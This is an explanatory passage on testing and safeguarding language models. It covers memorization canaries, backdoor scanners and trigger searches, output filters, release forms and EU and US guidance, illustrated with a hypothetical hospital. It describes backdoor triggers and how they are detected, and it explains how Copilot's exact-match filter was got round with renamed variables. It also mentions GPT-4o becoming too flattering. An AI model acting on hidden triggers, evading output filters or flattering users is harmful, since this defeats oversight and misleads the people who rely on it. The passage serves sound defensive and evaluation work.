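A developer can measure memorization with canaries, which are unique strings that it inserts into the training data for this purpose. Carlini, Liu and colleagues describe the method in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). For example, a developer could write a race report for a running club that doesn't exist and include a phone number with seven random digits. After training, it calculates how probable the model considers that number in its original sentence, does the same for all the other seven-digit numbers, and ranks them. The canary's exposure is

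exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the inserted canary).

There are 10 million possible numbers. If the inserted number ranks first, its exposure is log₂(10,000,000), or about 23.3. If it ranks 10,000th, its exposure is about 10, and if it ranks in the middle, 1. Numbers the model never trained on would have an average exposure of about 1.4, so a much higher figure is evidence of memorization.

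Ranking all 10 million numbers could take a lot of computing, so the developer can compare the canary with a random sample of, say, 10,000. If it ranks above all of them, its exposure is very probably above 11.

A canary with high exposure can't always be extracted. Carlini, Liu and colleagues tested the model behind Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10. The model assigned it about 1,000 times the probability of a typical alternative but was still unlikely to output it.

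The developer should insert some canaries once and others ten or a hundred times, at different points in training. It can then see how many copies lead to memorization and search the corpus for real phone numbers that appear at least that often. The hospital can't insert canaries into a finished model, but it can ask for the developer's results. It should also ask how long the canaries were and what they contained, because a model may memorize random digits differently from an ordinary sentence about someone's illness.

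Canaries also help developers keep test questions out of training data and detect when a model has trained on them. A model that has seen the tests may score well partly because it memorized the answers, and no company in the transparency index disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure capability. The files of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, contain a canary string so that developers can find and remove them. If a model can complete the string, it probably trained on a page that contained it.

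### Testing for leaks, bias and harmful answers

Developers can test a model for leaks with the extraction methods described earlier and with ordinary questions. Both approaches need software to detect leaks in the output. The software can compare the output with the training corpus, but a buyer who doesn't have the corpus can only search for things like phone numbers and then check whether they belong to real people.

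A common test for bias changes one detail of a prompt and compares the answers. The hospital could give the model two invented patient records that differ only in the patient's sex, and check whether both summaries mention the chest pain. Small differences take many trials to detect. If a model mentions a symptom for 52 percent of men and 50 percent of women, the hospital would need about 9,800 summaries for each sex to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

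Testers also have to choose the right detail to change. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) asked models about the writers of short texts in African American English and Standard American English. The models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English, although their answers to direct questions about African Americans were fairly positive. A developer who asked only direct questions would have missed the problem.

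To check for harmful output, testers send the model dangerous requests and use a classifier to judge whether the model complied. They should also send harmless requests on similar subjects, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score. The classifier makes mistakes, so people need to check a sample of its judgements. If the developer plans to publish the weights, testers should repeat the tests after fine-tuning the model on harmful examples.

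The hospital should write its own medical questions and have doctors grade the model's answers, because standard tests did not reveal the harm in a model that Alber and colleagues had poisoned.

### Searching for an unknown backdoor

A backdoor is much harder to test for because the tester doesn't know what triggers it and may not know what it does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from ordinary malware hidden in a model's files. Scanning software can find malware before anyone runs the model, but a backdoor consists only of weights that look much like any others.

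Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft developed for this purpose. It relies on the tendency of models to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor, and it works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. It collects 510 outputs with different settings, and some of these often contain poisoned training examples.
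2. It looks for strings that appear repeatedly in the outputs.
3. It scores pieces of these strings by their effect on the model. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from usual, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them changes the answers sharply.

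The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model output a fixed sentence and five of six that made it write insecure code. It requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behavior. It also doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this is a very small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 21 percent of clean models would still have a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a much lower rate would produce many false alarms on a site with many models. If ten of 10,000 models had backdoors and the scanner wrongly flagged 1 percent of the clean ones, it would find about nine backdoors and raise about 100 false alarms.

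*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested other methods on a collection of about 800 backdoored models. It assumed that the tester has the weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model. The most successful method tried each of about 24,000 tokens on its own in about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behavior. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

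The researchers had added the real trigger to the list, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Testing every token takes about 3.6 million answers. Testing every two-token trigger would take about 86 billion, because there are 576 million pairs. Three methods that search for a trigger using the model's internal calculations never found the real one, and instead found jailbreaks that also work on many clean models.

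False alarms were also common with single tokens. In one model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe, 97 percent of the random tokens produced the wrong label. Hughes and colleagues reduced this problem with a second measurement, which estimates how strongly a token suppresses the part of the model responsible for safe behavior. This measurement removed most of the jailbreaks from the list and kept nearly all the real triggers. They also argue that a model so easy to mislead is suspicious, and the hospital would have good reason to reject it whether or not it had a backdoor.

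Ordinary capability tests are little help in detecting backdoors. The backdoored models' average scores on four common tests were within about 2.5 percent of the clean models' averages. Scores on one of the tests, TruthfulQA, changed by up to 10 percent, but a buyer without a clean version of the model would not know what score to expect.

Other methods look for unusual changes in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows how sensitive these methods can be to ordinary differences in training. Its detector first flagged two of six clean models, apparently because they had trained at a slower rate than the others. After the researchers adjusted for the size of the weight changes, the detector flagged none of the six and still found every backdoor in that experiment. With only six clean models, though, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39 percent.

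All these methods do worse when the trigger is an idea instead of a specific string. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The 2026 study *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about fictional worlds such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to it. Hughes and colleagues also built models that become negative whenever a particular public figure comes up. Nobody would find that backdoor by trying random tokens, but someone who suspected the right figure could find it with a few questions.

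A backdoor scan that finds nothing is reasonable evidence against a short, fixed trigger of a kind the scanner has found before, but weak evidence against other backdoors. Developers can get better evidence about their own models by planting harmless backdoors during training, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, and reporting how many the scanner finds.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose that the developer tries 10,000 random prompts and finds no leaks. As with a clean sample of documents, this only puts an upper limit on the rate. If *n* independent tests find nothing, the highest leak rate *p* that they can't rule out with 95 percent confidence is

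p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 10,000 prompts, this is 0.03 percent.

| Tests without a leak | Highest leak rate still plausible | Leaks in a billion similar answers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

At a rate of 0.03 percent, ChatGPT's 18 billion messages a week would produce 5.4 million leaks. The hospital, which might summarize 50,000 records a year, would have 15 leaks a year. A test result that is good enough for one buyer may therefore be far from enough for another.

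The calculation also assumes that the software detects every leak. If it detects only half of them, the highest plausible rate doubles to 0.06 percent. The prompts have to resemble what real users will type. They also have to differ from one another, because 10,000 small variations on 100 questions provide much less evidence than 10,000 different questions. The developer has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

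Attackers don't choose their prompts at random, so the calculation barely applies to them. Suppose a backdoor's trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in a billion. The chance that 10,000 random tests include it is about one in 100,000, but the attacker who planted it can use it every time. Someone trying to extract a novel from the model will start with its opening sentence, and anyone who finds a prompt that works can repeat it or post it online.

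An attacker can search efficiently for a model's weaknesses without knowing them in advance. Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, looked for topics that models translate badly. Their program tried some topics at random and then returned to those where it had found the most errors. They estimate that a search costing $104 would find harder topics than a random search costing $10,403, although they simulated the larger budgets. An attacker can use the same strategy to find prompts that reveal private text, though the study looked for translation errors rather than leaks.

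Developers should therefore run both kinds of test. They can use random prompts to estimate how often ordinary users will see a problem, while skilled testers search for the worst thing the model can do. If the testers find nothing, developers can't use that result to estimate how often problems occur, because the testers didn't choose their prompts at random. Developers should instead report who searched, for how long, with which methods and with how much access to the model.

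### The NeurIPS checklist

Many researchers also release models and datasets, but few have a company's testing budget. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires authors to submit a checklist with each paper. One question is whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable and explain why. According to the guidelines, safeguards can include usage rules, restricted access and safety filters, and authors who release scraped datasets should describe how they avoided including unsafe images.

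The question is useful because authors have to think about safeguards before publication, and reviewers can challenge a poor answer. But authors decide for themselves whether their work is risky, and they may answer no if they justify it. Authors need only make a good-faith effort under the guidelines, and reviewers are very unlikely to search billions of images. Authors also often put their data online before review begins.

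Earlier experience suggests that such questions reveal few problems. LAION-5B won an award at NeurIPS in 2022, when the checklist already included a question about whether authors had discussed personal information and offensive content in their data. A year later, Thiel found the child sexual abuse images in the dataset. The current question is more specific, but an author could still answer yes by describing a filter that nobody has tested.

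NeurIPS could improve the checklist by asking authors who release a scraped dataset to report how many items people inspected, how many of those contained personal or illegal material, and how often the filter missed such material in a labeled test set. Authors could also say who will handle removal requests after the conference. Most research groups could do this in a few days, and reviewers would then have figures to check.

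## Release, safeguards and monitoring

Suppose a month after release, a model gives a stranger a running club organizer's phone number. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can block the number the same day. If anyone can download the weights, the developer can fix only its own copy.

### Four forms of release

A company can keep a model for internal use, give limited access to selected testers or customers, offer a public interface such as a chatbot or an API, or publish the weights.

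| Form of release | Can the developer filter outputs? | Can it see misuse? | Can it replace the model? | Can outsiders inspect the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes | Yes, by its own staff | Yes | No, unless invited |
| Limited access | Yes | Yes, with few users to watch | Yes | Only the chosen testers |
| Public interface | Yes | Partly, from logs | Yes | Only through prompts |
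| Open weights | Only in its own products | Only in its own products | Only its own copies | Yes, but usually not the training data |

Limited access gives this much control only if the developer keeps the weights. In early 2023, Meta sent the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly about a week after Meta announced the model.

A developer can start with internal use and widen access as it learns more, but it can't take back model weights once it has published them. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit coalition that includes technology companies, recommends internal testing and limited external releases for this reason, although it describes the practice as emerging and less explored.

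OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it worried that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It first published a small version with 124 million parameters, then larger versions in May and August. It published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. A staged release only helps with faults that somebody looks for before the next stage, and Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted personal details from GPT-2 after the full model was already public.

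### The case for and against open weights

The best argument for open weights is that outsiders can check the model. They can calculate the exact probability that it will produce a memorized passage, scan for backdoors and test whether fine-tuning brings back removed knowledge. They can do very little of this through a public chatbot, so researchers learned much of what they know about memorization and poisoning from open models.

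Open weights also give users more control. A hospital can run the model on its own computers, without sending patients' records to an outside company. It can also keep using the version it tested for as long as it likes, whereas a company that hosts a model may change or retire it.

The main argument against open release is that nobody can withdraw the model. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, was trained on data from LAION-5B. After Thiel found child sexual abuse images in that dataset, he recommended that people stop distributing models based on version 1.5 unless safety measures had been added to them. The company Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people soon posted their own copies.

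In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. It considered how much risk open weights add to what people could do without them. When a model leaks training data, the added risk depends on whether that data is already public. Leaking a phone number from a public web page adds fairly little risk, since a search engine may find the same page, but a model that leaks a private chat may be the only place where a stranger could get it. Developers therefore have a much stronger case for publishing the weights of a model trained on documented public text than of one trained on users' conversations. Developers who have trained a model on conversations could instead publish a version trained without them.

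### Checking requests and answers

A developer that hosts a model can check each request with an input classifier and each answer with an output classifier. An input classifier can stop an obvious request for a weapon recipe before the model runs. An output classifier can catch a bad answer to an innocent request, such as a real person's phone number in a sample email. It may also catch the effect of a backdoor even if the developer doesn't know the trigger, provided the effect is gibberish or insecure code, but it would probably miss a backdoor that makes the model recommend one brand of shoes.

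Even accurate classifiers block many harmless messages. If an input classifier wrongly blocked one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 18 billion weekly messages, it would block 18 million a week. Chatbots also usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so an output classifier must either judge unfinished sentences or make the user wait.

### Why blocking exact copies is not enough

To stop a model from reproducing its training data, a developer can compare each answer with the training corpus and block exact matches. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested GitHub Copilot's filter, which blocked suggestions that shared about 150 characters with public code. They gave Copilot the opening of a well-known function from the video game Quake, and the filter blocked the rest. When they changed the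 variable names to French, Copilot produced the whole function with French names, and the filter let it through because the code no longer matched the public version.

GitHub didn't publish its exact method, so the researchers built a stricter filter and tested it on open models with up to six billion parameters. Each time the model chooses a token, the filter checks whether it would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data and, if so, makes the model choose another. The researchers stored the sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact record that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally flags one that wasn't stored. Storing only repeated sequences reduced the record for an 800-gigabyte corpus to 1.6 gigabytes.

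This filter blocks every stored sequence but still lets close copies through. A model can change one token in ten and continue the passage, so a 50-token passage can keep about 45 of its original tokens. Without being told to evade the filter, the models misspelled words, altered punctuation or wrote "&" for "and". With no filter running, Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as much memorization when they counted close copies as when they counted only exact matches, although they warn that their automatic similarity score includes some false matches and misses some real ones.

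A filter that blocks ten-token matches with the training data can miss a phone number in a new sentence, because the number may be only four tokens long. Shortening the match to four tokens would block thousands of ordinary phrases. Comparing meanings instead of words would catch paraphrases, and researchers suggest borrowing methods from plagiarism detection. But a correct answer about the French Revolution means the same as many training documents, so the filter would need to distinguish copied expression from shared facts.

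An exact-match filter can even reveal information about the training data. If a model's answer always breaks off partway through a particular letter, an outsider can guess that the letter was in the training data. Blocking exact copies is still worthwhile because it stops long, obvious copying with little downside, but it doesn't justify claiming that the model never reveals its training data.

### Refusals and rules of use

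Developers also train assistants to refuse requests for private details. This works when someone asks directly for the organizer's mobile number, but may not when someone asks for "the usual race notice, with the contact line at the bottom". The assistant must also keep answering harmless questions, such as what number to call for a hospital appointment. Refusals therefore work best alongside a check that scans the output for personal data, whatever the user asked.

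Terms of use can ban attempts to extract training data, and the developer can close the accounts of people who break them. A limit on how often each account can use the model does more to slow an attacker, because extraction often takes many attempts. An attacker with 100 accounts could still make a few attempts from each, so the developer has to look for similar prompts across accounts.

People who download an open-weight model can ignore its license without the developer noticing. A license still matters to a business that wants to stay within the law, but it has little effect on an anonymous attacker.

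### Logs and the data they collect

Developers keep logs of prompts and answers so that they can find misuse and investigate complaints. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that misuse of its models often differed from what the company had feared most. This is a good reason to keep some logs, because a filter designed before release can only target the misuse that somebody expected.

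A safety log carries the same risks as any other store of private chats, including demands from courts. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times* case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The order to keep saving new chats ended that September. Developers can also train models on chats from safety logs, as Anthropic can with flagged chats.

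The risk from stored logs grows with the time the developer keeps them. If a hospital sent 50,000 records a year to a model, the log would hold about 4,100 records at any time if the developer kept each for 30 days, and 250,000 if it kept them for five years. A developer can delete ordinary conversations quickly, keep flagged ones for longer, and record who opens them. Short retention makes a slow attack harder to investigate, but keeping everyone's conversations for years exposes far more people's data than the attacks the log might reveal.

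In *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet*, Longpre, Biderman and colleagues (2024) found that developers often have limited plans for monitoring use, or exaggerate what monitoring and watermarking can do. They recommend planning for restricted access, watermarking and misuse reports, but acknowledge that these don't always help.

### Reports, corrections and withdrawal

People outside the company will find many of the faults that testing missed. The person whose phone number leaks may not have an account, so the reporting form should be open to everyone. It should ask for the exact prompt and answer, so that the developer can rerun the prompt several hundred times to see how often the leak recurs. Researchers also need a private way to report a fault before they publish it. Ippolito and colleagues sent their results to GitHub and OpenAI first, which gave the companies time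 to respond before others could copy the method.

The developer can then choose the smallest correction that works. It can block a single phone number from the model's outputs almost immediately. If the whole model behaves badly, the developer can return to the previous version, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o became too flattering, but only if it has kept that version ready to run. Retraining takes much longer, and approximate unlearning usually leaves the knowledge in the weights. If the harm is serious, the developer should suspend the affected feature while it works on a lasting correction.

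If the weights are public, the developer can publish a corrected model, ask hosting sites to remove the old one and warn the people who use it. A warning only reaches people who know that their product contains the model.

### Warning the companies that build on a model

*Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard it can be to find the medical models built on an earlier model. The researchers started with PLIP, a widely used model that connects medical images with text, which its developers had trained on Twitter posts and 32,000 images from LAION-5B. They found four other medical models that used PLIP, including one for predicting features of breast tumors. Reviewing each later model took at least two hours, and the whole search took more than 60 hours.

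This is weak evidence that the medical models learned from illegal images. At the rate Thiel found in LAION-5B, a random selection of 32,000 images would have had about a 2 percent chance of including a suspected abuse image. Images chosen for medical use would probably carry an even smaller risk. But the developers of the later models may not have known they needed to check, and Twitter's rules on using its data had changed since PLIP's developers collected theirs.

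Wang and colleagues propose a machine-readable record for each model that lists the models and datasets used to build it. They made more than 50 such records. If a listed model or dataset turned out to be faulty, software could warn everyone who had built on it, as it already does for faulty software packages. The warnings would depend on the quality of the records, and a company that keeps its data secret could leave out the most important entry.

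The developer knows how it made the model, and the deployer (the organization that uses the model) knows where a mistake would hurt someone. Their contract should therefore require the developer to report known faults and announce changes, and the deployer to stay within agreed uses and report serious errors. A deployer that fine-tunes the model needs to repeat the safety tests, since even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards.

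### What published guidance requires

OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published an early set of shared principles, the *Joint Recommendation for Language Model Deployment*, in June 2022. It recommends that developers prohibit misuse and enforce the ban, for example with content filters, limits on use and checks for unusual activity. It also recommends documenting known weaknesses and reducing bias in training data. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic, Google Cloud and two university research centers supported the recommendations. The recommendations were a sensible start but set no error rates or deadlines. The three companies hoped they would apply to open models too, although several of the measures only work if the developer hosts the model.

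The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide, the *Generative AI Profile*, in July 2024. It describes 12 risks and suggests just over 200 actions, which include testing whether a model reveals training data or personal information, planning for incidents and making sure developers can deactivate the system. Each organization decides which actions suit its own risks, so two companies can both follow the profile and do quite different things.

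In May 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published guidance on AI data security. It advises organizations to record where data came from, use hashes and digital signatures to detect tampering, encrypt data and delete it securely. These steps help protect against altered files and stolen logs, but not against pages that were already false or unlawful when the developer collected them.

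The EU's code of practice from July 2025 has a stronger legal connection, because companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) requires signatories to use proportionate technical safeguards against infringing outputs. They must also ban infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users about such uses in the documentation. Signatories must give copyright holders a contact point and act on well-founded complaints within a reasonable time.

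Communia (2025), a group that campaigns for the public domain, points out that the final code dropped an earlier measure aimed at memorization in the model itself. A signatory can therefore rely on an output filter while the memorized text stays in the weights. Relying on a filter is reasonable for a hosted chatbot, but it is a much weaker safeguard for a model that people can download and run without the filter. Signing the code also doesn't protect a company from copyright claims.

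A separate chapter on safety covers only the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the chapter requires developers to define measurable levels of risk before they decide on a release, and to keep monitoring the model and reporting incidents afterwards. Developers still choose how much risk to accept, but setting the limit early makes it harder to raise when a model exceeds it.

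| Guidance | Legal status | What it adds after release |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 joint recommendations | Voluntary | Rules of use and enforcement |
| NIST profile | Voluntary | Incident plans and a way to shut down |
| CISA and partner agencies | Voluntary | Protection of stored data |
| EU code | Voluntary to sign, then a way to show compliance with the law | Output safeguards, complaints and, for advanced models, incident reports |
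| EU AI Act | Binding | Documents for deployers, a copyright policy and a data summary |

A customer can make voluntary guidance binding by writing it into a contract. The contract should name specific actions, because a promise to "follow NIST" leaves the developer to decide what that means.

### What is known about compliance

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 organizations that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta has not signed, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Companies that do not sign the code must still obey the AI Act and show their compliance in some other way.

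Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* adds that the Commission opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model. A deployer that suspects a developer of breaking the rules can therefore report it to the Commission.

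The office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Some of the requests asked about safety, security and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. That is a large number, given that a company can meet the summary requirement by filling in a form. However, some of these companies may not have been breaking the law, because providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

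By November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter in which three campaign groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to check those claims and move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Their complaint is fair, because a company's signature and published policy are promises, and regulators can't tell from them how often its filters fail.

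### A hypothetical hospital

The imaginary hospital from earlier wants a model to summarize 50,000 patient records a year. The model was trained on scraped web text and users' chats. The hospital can't inspect that data, but it can decide what the model is allowed to do and who checks its summaries.

It should first ask the developer:

- Did the training chats include conversations about health, how did users agree, and what happened to details about other people?
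- How many copies of a canary did it take before the model memorized it, and how many personal details did the filters miss in a labeled test?
- Which other models or datasets does this model depend on, and has a regulator or court found a violation involving any of them?
- Will the developer store the hospital's records, let anyone read them or train on them?
- How much notice will it give before changing the model, and how soon will it report a serious fault?

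The hospital should put the answers about its own records and about notice into the contract, and decide who runs the model. A large hospital with good technical staff may prefer open weights, because it can store the records on its own computers, scan the model for backdoors and keep using the version it tested. It would then have to maintain the filters and watch for warnings itself. A smaller hospital is probably safer with a hosted model and a strict contract than with a server its staff don't have time to update.

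Next, the hospital should run the model alongside normal work for four weeks without letting staff use its summaries for treatment. That would produce about 3,800 summaries, which doctors could check in about 320 hours at five minutes each. If they found no dangerous omissions, the true rate could still be as high as 0.08 percent, or about 40 dangerous summaries a year. That result would justify using the model as an aid, but not removing the clinician who checks the record.

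The hospital can restrict the model much more tightly than a developer can restrict a public chatbot. The model should be able to read only one patient's record at a time and have no access to web search, email or prescribing software. Each statement in the summary should link to the entry it came from. Referral letters come from outside the hospital, so one could contain the trigger for a backdoor in the model. If that happened, a model that can only write a summary would do less damage than one that can send messages or change a prescription.

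Everything in a summary should come from the patient's record, which gives the hospital a simple check that the developer of a general chatbot lacks. If software finds a name, phone number or drug dose in the summary that isn't in the record, it can hold the summary for review. This can catch both invented details and details memorized from training, without a search of the training corpus. It won't catch a missing allergy or a misleading sentence made of correct facts.

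After the trial, doctors could check a random 2 percent of summaries in full, or 1,000 a year. If 40 summaries a year contained a dangerous omission, this sample would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one of them. Clinicians therefore need a button for reporting errors as they use the summaries, and someone needs the authority to switch the model off. Staff also have to be able to work without the model, or people will be reluctant to switch it off. The hospital should record which version wrote each summary, repeat its tests after every update and delete its own logs once it no longer needs them.

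From December 2, 2027, European law will require some organizations that use high-risk AI to assess its effect on people's rights before they start using it, and the European Commission has published a draft form for this. A tool that decides which emergency patients to treat first would count as high-risk, but one that only summarizes records might not, although the hospital should check whether it counts as a medical device.

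The hospital should decline the model if the developer won't promise in writing to keep patients' records out of training, or reserves the right to change the model without notice. It should also decline if testing reveals a real person's medical details, because one confirmed leak suggests there are others. If the trial shows that busy doctors approve summaries without reading the record, the hospital shouldn't rely on their review as a safeguard. The hospital doesn't need to refuse a model just because nobody has read all its training data, since that would rule out every large model it could buy.
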